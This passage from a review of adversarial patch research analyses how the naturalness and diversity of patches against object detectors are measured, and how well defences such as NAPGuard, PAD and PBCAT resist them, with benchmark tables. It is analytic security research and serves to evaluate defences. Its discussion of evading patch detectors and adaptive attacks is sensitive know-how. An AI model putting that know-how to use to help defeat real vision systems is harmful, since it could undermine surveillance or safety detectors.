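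Eye tracking showed that participants looked more at the car, and that their gaze was more concentrated, in pictures they rated as less natural. DAS, the attack with the smiling face, was designed to escape human attention, but participants' gaze patterns for it were not distinct from those for the other attacks. This casts some doubt on the design. It does not settle whether a passer-by would notice DAS, because the participants knew they would have to rate each picture and so had a reason to inspect the car.

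An undated paper on traffic signs gives weaker evidence. In *Generating Naturalistic Adversarial Patch Using Generative AI for Robustness Evaluation*, Sya’ban, Rinaldi and Rahardjo trained a generator with a discriminator and a seed-consistency loss to turn simple doodles into patches that disrupt YOLOv8, a 2023 detector. They chose doodles because these resemble the graffiti and stickers often found on signs. Twenty-four people rated and ranked images with the original doodles and with the finished patches. Average naturalness was 43.1% for the doodles and 32.6% for the patches, so the attack lowered it by about ten points. Most of the patches' shortfall from 100% was already present in the doodles.

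The participants ranked the most effective patches as the least natural. This fits a trade-off between attack strength and naturalness, but patch size could also explain it. Errors in locating the signs made some patches too large and others too small. A larger patch would probably disrupt the detector more and look less natural. The attack was also weak, lowering the detector's mAP by 8%, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for the survey.

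Sya’ban and colleagues also saw the generator collapse during tuning. Under some settings it kept producing a few effective but monotonous patterns, even though training included a seed-consistency loss. They report no diversity score, but the observation suggests that seed consistency is not enough to prevent collapse.

### Scores based on a reference picture

Surveys are slow, so many researchers calculate a score instead. SSIM and LPIPS, described earlier as measures of diversity, can also compare a patched photograph with the original or a patch with its seed image. They measure how much the image has changed, which doesn't reliably show whether it looks natural. If a patch replaces a photograph of a dog with an equally good photograph of a cat, the similarity drops even though the picture looks just as natural.

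The size of the patch also distorts scores for whole photographs. Suppose a garish patch covers 5% of a photograph and looks nothing like what it replaced. SSIM is 1 in the unchanged 95% and about 0 under the patch, so the average is about 0.95, an excellent score for a patch that anyone could spot.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *MVPatch*, compare the patch with a chosen source picture and use a grey square and random noise as reference points. Let c be the cosine similarity between an image and the source picture, and e the Euclidean distance between them. For a patch P, a grey square g and random noise n, the score is

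50 × { w [ (c(P) − c(g)) / (1 − c(g)) + (c(P) − c(n)) / (1 − c(n)) ] + (1 − w) [ (e(g) − e(P)) / e(g) + (e(n) − e(P)) / e(n) ] }

The distance terms in the printed formula have the wrong sign, so a patch would score higher for being less like the source. With the signs corrected and w = 0.7, the formula reproduces the published scores for the patches. By construction, the source picture always scores 100 for naturalness, and would do so even if it were a square of noise.

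The lower end of the scale is also misleading. Zhou and colleagues list both the grey square and the random noise at 0, but the formula gives about 27 for the grey square and −69 for the noise. Their least natural patch scores 35.59, only about nine points above the grey square's calculated score. The gap is small partly because cosine similarity ignores overall brightness and is high for most pairs of images, since pixel values are never negative. The grey square has a similarity of 97.45% to the source, while the patches range from 97.61% to 99.44%.

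As the weight on similarity rose from 1 to 3, the score rose from 35.59 to 81.01 and the attack became somewhat weaker. Zhou and colleagues chose a weight of 2.5, which gives a score of 76.08, because feedback from 20 participants indicated that patches above 75 generally looked more natural. They do not publish the participants' ratings. The threshold may not carry over to other source pictures, because the grey square's similarity depends on the source's contrast, so a score of 75 could correspond to a different degree of visible change.

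*BadPatch* calculates its CLIP score by comparing the patch with a description of the reference picture written by GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images. This allows more variation than comparing pixels, because a dog in a new pose can still match "a brown dog". But a badly distorted dog may also match, while a flawless photograph of a tulip will not. The score is therefore a better measure of whether the patch still shows the same subject than of whether it looks real.

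*BadPatch* may also be an unusually favourable case for this score. It makes its patches with Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP's text encoder to encode prompts, so the generator and the score depend on related networks. CLIP could give high scores to features that Stable Diffusion produces for a given prompt even where people see little resemblance to the prompt.

A second round of optimisation lowered the similarity for all four detectors in one comparison:

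| Detector attacked | CLIP similarity after one round (%) | CLIP similarity after two rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-tiny | 77.1 | 72.1 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 77.6 | 69.4 |
| YOLOv5s | 73.2 | 60.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 72.9 | 60.8 |

ASR rose by only 1.2 to 4.3 points in return. The paper's main attack results come from patches after two rounds, so the lower similarities apply to them. Without human ratings, it is hard to say whether a fall from 73% to 60% is barely visible or obvious.

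FID needs no matching reference picture, but it can't rate a single patch, and its score mixes naturalness with variety. The score also depends on which real images are used for comparison, so excellent pictures of dogs will score badly against photographs of flowers. Li and colleagues did not test FID, but they tested a related method, GIQA, which rates single images by how close their features are to those of real images. Its ratings hardly agreed with people's, with a rank correlation of at most 0.15.

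### Which scores agree with people

Li and colleagues compared 14 scores, including their own, with the human ratings. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a score ranks the pictures in the same order as people do, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if they are exact opposites. The first column below is for the simulated cars, and the second is for 504 real photographs, which another group of people rated in the same way. The last four scores come from networks trained on the ratings of the simulated cars.

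| Score | Simulated cars | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| LPIPS | 0.10 | −0.27 |
| E-LPIPS, a version of LPIPS meant to resist adversarial patterns | 0.41 | −0.38 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| RankIQA | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| HyperIQA | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| DPA, which also learned from people's gaze | 0.75 | 0.43 |

SSIM was the best of the existing scores on the simulated cars, but Li and colleagues advise against using it or LPIPS as evidence of naturalness in physical attacks. SSIM's moderate agreement with human ratings may come partly from distance. When the car is far away, the attack changes fewer pixels and people also rate the picture as more natural, so SSIM and the ratings would rise together even if SSIM scored natural and unnatural patterns alike.

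LPIPS measures difference, so a useful version should correlate negatively with naturalness unless the researchers reversed its sign. LPIPS and E-LPIPS each have a positive correlation in one column and a negative one in the other, so each must rank one of the two sets the wrong way round under either convention. Li and colleagues suggest that adversarial patterns disturb the fixed networks used to compute such scores, a risk noted earlier for LPIPS that also applies to CLIP and FID.

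Learning from human ratings made by far the largest difference. On the simulated cars, a plain ResNet-50 trained on ordinary image-quality data reached an agreement with human ratings of only 0.11, compared with 0.69 after training on the new ratings. Li and colleagues' network, DPA, raised this to 0.75 by also learning to attend to the areas that people looked at. Every trained network did much worse on real photographs, where RankIQA fell from one of the best scores to slightly below zero. A score that agrees with people on one kind of picture, such as painted cars, may therefore fail on another, such as a dog on a T-shirt.

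Patch researchers usually need to know which of two attacks looks more natural, and the correlations may not measure how well a score predicts this. Li and colleagues describe the correlations as averages over the different types of attack. If they calculated a correlation within each type first, the figures show how well a score orders different views of the same attack. A score could do this well and still be bad at comparing different attacks.

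Even a score that closely matches human ratings can fail once an attacker optimises for it. The score is then another fixed network to fool, and the search may find patches that score well without looking natural. The same risk would apply to a vision-language model used to judge patches. A score used to make patches needs a new check against human ratings of those patches.

### Measuring whether people notice

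A test of stealth has to hide its purpose from the participants. Researchers could show people a short video of a busy shop and ask them to count the shopping bags, then ask whether anyone's clothing looked unusual. One group would see a person in the adversarial T-shirt, a second would see the same person in an ordinary printed T-shirt, and a third would see them in a plain one. If 30% mention the adversarial shirt and 25% mention the ordinary print, the patch is hardly more noticeable than an ordinary print. If 30% mention the adversarial shirt and nobody mentions the ordinary print, the patch is much more noticeable, which is a serious weakness for the attacker.

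The question about clothing alerts the participant, so each person provides only one usable answer, and the test needs many more people than the surveys above. If five out of 24 people notice the patch, the 95% interval runs from 9% to 40%. Narrowing it to about five points either side of 20% takes roughly 250 people per group. Kazoom and colleagues count a patch as realistic if at least eight of ten people find that it blends into the scene. This standard covers the setting, which most surveys neglect, but ten people are also too few, because eight out of ten is compatible with a true share anywhere from 49% to 94%.

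A timed search is more suitable for security guards who know about adversarial patches. Participants would look for patches in a series of photographs, some of which contain only ordinary prints. Without these ordinary photographs, someone who flags every printed shirt would appear to detect patches perfectly. If people flag 60% of adversarial patches and 50% of ordinary prints, they can barely tell the two apart.

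Average search time can be misleading if it leaves out people who never find the patch. Suppose 5 out of 100 people find one patch, each within two seconds, while 95 find another in four seconds on average. The first patch has the shorter average time, although it is much better hidden. Reporting the share of people who have found each patch after two, five and ten seconds avoids this problem.

The test should also include several patches from each method, because the votes for Diff-NAT varied widely between patches. As with diversity scores, researchers should draw the patches at random from those that pass a threshold for attack strength. They should also publish attack results for the patches people saw.

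## Evidence from defences and from large sets of patches

Defences provide a practical test of both diversity and stealth. A detector trained on a hundred patches that look different but exploit the same weakness may still fail against a patch that exploits another. A program that has learned to find noisy, garish patches may also overlook one that looks like a picture of a dog. In both cases, the result depends on the defender's training patches as much as on the attacker's patch.

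### 375 separate searches

Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Eigenpatches*, made 375 patches for the 2022 detector YOLOv7-tiny. They ran a separate search for each patch, starting from random pixels and following the method of Thys and colleagues. The searches used five combinations of settings, including how far the patch could rotate and how large it was.

The researchers then looked for common structure with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the pixel patterns that account for most of the variation in a set. It approximates each patch as

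P ≈ w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ

where the patterns E are the same for every patch and only the weights w differ. AP was 0.74 with plain grey squares and 0.46 with the original patches. Rebuilding the patches from two patterns gave 0.63, from 64 patterns 0.57 and from 256 patterns 0.51. Compared with grey squares, two shared patterns therefore keep 39% of the original patches' effect, although each rebuilt patch can differ from the others in only two numbers. The separate searches evidently found something in common, but much of the effect depends on finer details.

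Another test by Bayer and colleagues shows that attack strength is a poor measure of diversity. They computed two patterns from only two patches and rebuilt all 375 patches from those patterns. AP was 0.52, almost as low as with 256 patterns. Its standard deviation was only 0.01, probably because the rebuilt patches hardly varied and at best resembled one of the two source patches.

*Traversing the Subspace of Adversarial Patches* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2024) compares PCA with two kinds of autoencoder, which compress each patch to two numbers and then rebuild it. One of them, the conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), also receives the combination of settings used to make the patch, and has an extra loss that keeps the compressed numbers close to a normal distribution.

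| Patch on the person | Mean AP |
|---|---|
| None | 0.96 |
| Grey square | 0.84 |
| Original patch | 0.57 |
| Rebuilt with PCA, 64 patterns | 0.70 |
| Rebuilt with an autoencoder | 0.73 |
| Rebuilt with the CVAE | 0.72 |

The rebuilt patches keep 41% to 52% of the originals' effect relative to grey squares. These values are not comparable with those from 2023, when the same detector scored only 0.73 without patches.

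The CVAE failed to reproduce most of the patches and returned many that looked alike. A likely cause is the extra loss, which is lowest when the compressed numbers carry no information about the patch. The network could then return one average patch for each combination of settings. The attack loss can't be the direct cause, because the CVAE was trained without one. The CVAE's AP was within 0.02 of the other two methods, so comparing attack strength would not have revealed the problem.

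On one photograph, patches made with the same settings also tended to change the detector's internal activations in similar ways. Changing the settings may therefore produce more variety than repeating a search from new random starts, but one photograph is weak evidence for this.

### One training patch or many

Bayer and colleagues also trained YOLOv7-tiny from scratch on CrowdHuman, a collection of crowd photographs, with a patch on about a quarter of the people. They tested it on the INRIA pedestrian photographs:

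| Patches in training | AP, no patches in test | AP, grey squares | AP, 375 original patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| One original | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Ten originals | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| PCA samples, four versions | 0.83–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.90–0.94 |
| Autoencoder samples | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| CVAE samples | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.92 |

One patch raises AP under attack by 0.09, and ten raise it by 0.11. Variety seems to add very little, and the researchers conclude that a small set of originals or PCA samples is enough.

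But the attack in this test was very weak, so the defence had little to resist. When trained without patches, the detector scored 0.84 under attack and 0.85 with grey squares, so the patches did hardly more harm than an ordinary obstruction. They had targeted YOLOv7-tiny with its standard weights, but the test used a newly trained version.

The detectors trained on patches also did better on pictures with patches than on pictures without them. With ten training patches, AP was 0.95 under attack and 0.84 on ordinary photographs. Bayer and colleagues think the detector uses the patches to help it find people. If it has learned that a patch means a person, it will do well in a test that puts a patch on every person, and one training patch may be enough for it to learn this. Repeating the experiment with patches on only 5% of people largely removed the loss on ordinary photographs. AP under attack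 was then 0.92 with one training patch and 0.95 with ten, a slightly larger gain from variety than before, though each figure comes from a single training run.

All 375 test patches also come from the same family. They were made with the same detector, photographs and method, and the PCA and autoencoder samples derive from the test patches themselves. The experiment suggests that training on one member of a family can prepare a detector for the others. It can't show how well the detector would handle a generated clothing texture, a natural-looking image of a dog or a patch optimised against its new weights.

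### Training against a generator

A generator can supply new patches while the defender trains. Vax-a-Net, a 2020 method by Gittings and colleagues, first trains only the generator, as described earlier. It then alternates between training the generator and the classifier, so each improves against the other.

The researchers tested the defended VGG-19 with patches made by the method of Brown and colleagues, covering 10% of the picture. The undefended network classified 4.1% of patched pictures correctly. After Vax-a-Net training, it classified 64.2% correctly when the patches targeted the original network and 41.0% when they targeted the defended one. The training therefore also protects against patches from another method, but much less when the attacker optimises them against the new weights.

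Gittings and colleagues came closest to testing variety when they changed the number of target classes from 1 to 50. The share of pictures classified correctly stayed about the same, and targeted attacks mostly succeeded slightly more often with more classes. The exception was large patches on two of the three networks, where training on very few classes gave weaker protection. They take this as a sign that variety among classes has value, but they did not measure variety within a class.

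Even a collapsed generator could give the classifier varied training material over time, because it has to change its patch once the classifier has learned to resist the current one. Vax-a-Net provides some evidence of this. The generator's patches became less successful against the original network as training continued, so they must have been changing. Repeating the training with the same latent vector in every step would separate variety over time from variety at any one moment.

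Li and Ji (2021), in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (GDPA), use a generator that receives a photograph and returns both a patch and a position for it. It has no latent vector, so all its variety comes from the photographs and from changes during training. They compared it with an older defence that searches for a position and then optimises a patch for each photograph:

| Test | Standard training | Older defence | GDPA |
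|---|---|---|---|
| Faces with adversarial glasses, accuracy (%) | 0.0 | 85.9 | 94.9 |
| ImageNet with a patch over 5% of the picture, accuracy (%) | 0.1 | 50.6 | 53.2 |

The older defence also makes a separate patch for every photograph, so GDPA's advantage can't simply come from having many patches. It may come from choosing the pattern and position together, or from differences in training. Both this comparison and the Vax-a-Net tests show that generated patches are useful for training, but neither isolates the benefit of a varied generator.

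### Natural-looking patches and patch-detecting software

Many defences look for the patch without changing the victim model. Zheng and colleagues compared nine such defences in their 2025 benchmark, four of which appear in the next table. SAC marks patch pixels with a network trained on patched pictures. NAPGuard, from 2024, is an object detector trained to find patches, especially natural-looking ones. NutNet learns to reconstruct clean images and flags areas it reconstructs badly. PAD needs no training on patches and looks for regions that differ from their surroundings. These defences then fill in the flagged area, usually with black, before the victim detector runs.

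T-SEA, an attack from 2023, and the patch by Thys and colleagues both come from pixel optimisation, and the clothing texture comes from the generator of Hu and colleagues. The figures are AP for people in per cent:

| Attack | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | NutNet | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.57 | 48.79 | 79.21 | 68.03 | 73.55 |
| Patch by Thys and colleagues | 33.89 | 52.37 | 74.36 | 72.32 | 68.36 |
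| Clothing texture | 44.41 | 58.75 | 68.20 | 80.16 | 72.78 |
| NAP (pretrained GAN) | 73.48 | 73.47 | 81.26 | 80.50 | 83.15 |
| DM-NAP (diffusion) | 71.23 | 71.42 | 74.01 | 81.32 | 84.59 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude from the small improvement in AP that defences perform poorly against natural-looking patches. SAC does nothing useful against either of the two natural-looking patches. However, these patches were also much weaker to begin with, so the defences had less AP to recover. An attacker would care more about the AP that remains with the defence on, and by that measure one of the conspicuous patches is the best choice against all four defences in the table.

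A fairer comparison is the share of lost AP that each defence restores. Without patches, AP averaged 92.70% across the benchmark's detectors. NAPGuard restores 76% of the loss from T-SEA but only 40% of the loss from NAP and 13% of the loss from DM-NAP. PAD restores 66%, 50% and 62% of these losses, respectively. No defence could restore all the lost AP, because the blacked-out area still covers part of the person. Natural-looking patches therefore escape NAPGuard and SAC, which were trained on example patches, but have much less of an advantage against PAD.

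The overlap between the area a defence flags and the true patch area measures stealth more directly. With NAPGuard, this overlap is 77% for T-SEA, 35% for DM-NAP and 11% for NAP. With NutNet, it is 18% for T-SEA and 39% for NAP. The stealthiest patch can therefore differ from one defence to another.

The benchmark probably understates how strong natural-looking patches can be. NAP and DM-NAP left average APs of about 22% and 18% across six detectors in their own papers, but more than 70% in the benchmark. The conventional patch also did worse in the benchmark than in the NAP paper's tests, but the AP it left rose only from about 15% to 34%. The benchmark includes other detectors and more varied photographs, which could account for part of the change. However, the natural-looking patches weakened much more than the conventional one, so the versions tested may have been poor examples of their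 methods.

### High frequencies or unfamiliar patterns

Zheng and colleagues compared the frequency content of five kinds of patch and found little difference between natural-looking and conspicuous ones at high frequencies, which carry fine detail. Earlier researchers had thought that natural-looking patches evade defences because their fine detail resembles that of their surroundings. Zheng and colleagues instead propose that natural-looking patches evade defences because their data distribution differs from that of the patches that defences can recognise.

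Their evidence is the FID between patches from different attacks. For patches made against Faster R-CNN, the three conspicuous types are 57 to 75 apart. NAP and DM-NAP are 138 from each other and 149 to 173 from the conspicuous types. NAP and DM-NAP are also farther from clean samples (159 and 156) than the conspicuous types are (91 to 127). By this measure, the natural-looking patches do not closely resemble clean images, so resemblance can't explain why they escape.

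An exception supports the proposed explanation better than the general pattern does. Zheng and colleagues found that the clothing texture made against YOLOv2 was unusually far from all the other patches, with FIDs between 142 and 247. With NAPGuard on, AP was 47.48% against this texture, compared with 55.92% against DM-NAP and 72.87% against T-SEA. NAPGuard therefore did worse against a conspicuous but unusual texture than against a picture of a dog, which suggests that unfamiliarity matters more than naturalness.

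However, the FID between NAP's patch for YOLOv2 and T-SEA's was only 90, so natural-looking patches are not always far from the rest. More importantly, the researchers did not measure the relevant distance, which is between a new patch and the patches that a defence learned from. The comparison also does not measure diversity within each attack, because the benchmark has only one patch per attack and detector.

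### Retraining on varied patches

Retraining the defences is a stronger test. The benchmark's dataset, APDE, applies 94 patches to 1,000 photographs each and uses 60% of the resulting images for training. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, NAPGuard and Adyolo, a version of YOLO with an added class for patches. They left two attacks, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, out of training. The table shows AP before and after retraining, in per cent:

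| Attack | SAC | Adyolo | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 51.8 → 71.6 | 66.6 → 72.5 | 83.6 → 86.3 |
| Patch by Thys and colleagues | 56.5 → 73.3 | 65.5 → 72.1 | 78.5 → 85.1 |
| Clothing texture | 58.2 → 71.4 | 63.5 → 70.9 | 68.5 → 85.3 |
| NAP | 70.0 → 76.9 | 72.9 → 78.5 | 79.0 → 85.4 |
| DM-NAP | 68.5 → 76.5 | 69.3 → 76.8 | 71.4 → 85.7 |
| AdvCloak (not in training) | 4.2 → 71.3 | 18.3 → 22.4 | 52.2 → 73.2 |
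| AdvTshirt (not in training) | 34.3 → 64.5 | 8.2 → 37.5 | 50.2 → 70.9 |

The average gain of 15.09 points from the first section is the mean of all 21 comparisons. The gain averages 9.6 points for the five familiar attacks and 28.7 for the two unfamiliar ones. SAC's gain of 67 points against AdvCloak raises the second average considerably, but all six results for unfamiliar attacks improved.

After retraining, NAPGuard scores about 85% to 86% against all five familiar attacks, so DM-NAP no longer has an advantage against it. This kind of software can therefore detect natural-looking patches when trained on them. But the two unfamiliar attacks both optimise pixels directly without restricting their patches to natural images, so the benchmark doesn't show whether training on NAP and DM-NAP would help NAPGuard find a natural-looking patch from a third method.

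The result also doesn't show what NAPGuard has learned to recognise. DM-NAP's patch is a picture of a Pomeranian, and the retrained software might flag any square picture of a dog on a person. The benchmark's clean photographs can't reveal this mistake because they have no added pictures. Pasting unaltered pictures of dogs onto people would show how many ordinary printed shirts the software would flag.

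The usefulness of a training set depends on more than its number of designs. Zheng and colleagues also retrained the defences on two older collections, Apricot and GAP. Apricot has 60 kinds of patch in 1,011 images, and GAP has 25 kinds in 9,266. Adyolo reached 17.31% against AdvTshirt after training on Apricot, 29.83% after GAP and 37.53% after APDE. NAPGuard, originally trained on GAP, fell from 50.21% to 41.27% after retraining on Apricot. APDE has the most designs but also by far the most images, so its advantage could come from either. Training on equal numbers of images with 5, 25 and 94 designs would separate the two effects.

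In the YOLOv7-tiny experiment, the additional training patches came from the family used in the test, and one patch had already achieved most of the gain. APDE instead adds patches from other methods and detectors, and the largest gains are against attacks that the defences had not learned. The two results are compatible if variety between families matters more than variety within one, but no experiment compares them directly.

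### Attackers who know the defence

The benchmark patches described so far targeted only the victim detector, but an adaptive attacker also optimises against the defence. For NAPGuard and Adyolo, Zheng and colleagues added the defence's output to the attack loss, so that a patch scored better if the defence missed it. Adaptive attacks substantially weakened many of the defences. SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD held up well, partly because the attacker cannot get a usable gradient from its complex segmentation model. A patch can therefore evade a defence without looking natural to people, since the attacker can optimise for evasion and naturalness separately.

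*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks throughout. It changes the victim detector's training instead of searching for patches. In each training step, it picks a random area on an object of any class the detector recognises, divides it into 64 small squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients. It strongly alters the pixels in those squares and adds a faint perturbation to the whole picture. The random position is meant to stop the detector from using the patch to infer where an object's box should be. A similar shortcut may have affected the YOLOv7-tiny results.

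The tests include AdvCaT, a clothing pattern from 2023 that resembles ordinary camouflage. The victim model is Faster R-CNN, a design from 2015, and the figures are AP for people in per cent:

| Defence | Patch by Thys and colleagues | Clothing texture | AdvCaT camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| NAPGuard | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Training with faint perturbations only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
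| Training with patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

NAPGuard offers almost no protection against either kind of clothing. It was trained on patches, whereas both clothing patterns cover most of the body, so the failure again involves unfamiliar attacks as well as adaptive ones.

The training results complicate the case for varied patches, because a large supply of different patches is not enough by itself and a defence can gain a lot of protection without one. Training with patches alone uses fresh patches for different photographs, yet it gives no protection even against the conventional patch. Training with faint perturbations works much better, although it uses no patches. Choosing the small squares at random instead of by gradient also lowers PBCAT's AP against the clothing texture to 14.2%. However, Li and colleagues did not measure how diverse their training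 patches were, so the patches may all have exploited a narrow range of weaknesses.

AdvCaT's natural look gave it no consistent advantage against PBCAT. On Faster R-CNN, it was only slightly more effective than the conspicuous clothing texture. On FCOS, a single-pass detector, it was much more effective, with an AP of 26.0% under AdvCaT and 55.1% under the texture. On DN-DETR, a transformer from 2022, the texture was more effective, with an AP of 16.8% compared with 56.8% under AdvCaT. NAP barely fooled the detectors trained with PBCAT, but Li and colleagues tested it only as a transfer attack. Running a new NAP search against the defended detector would be a harder test.
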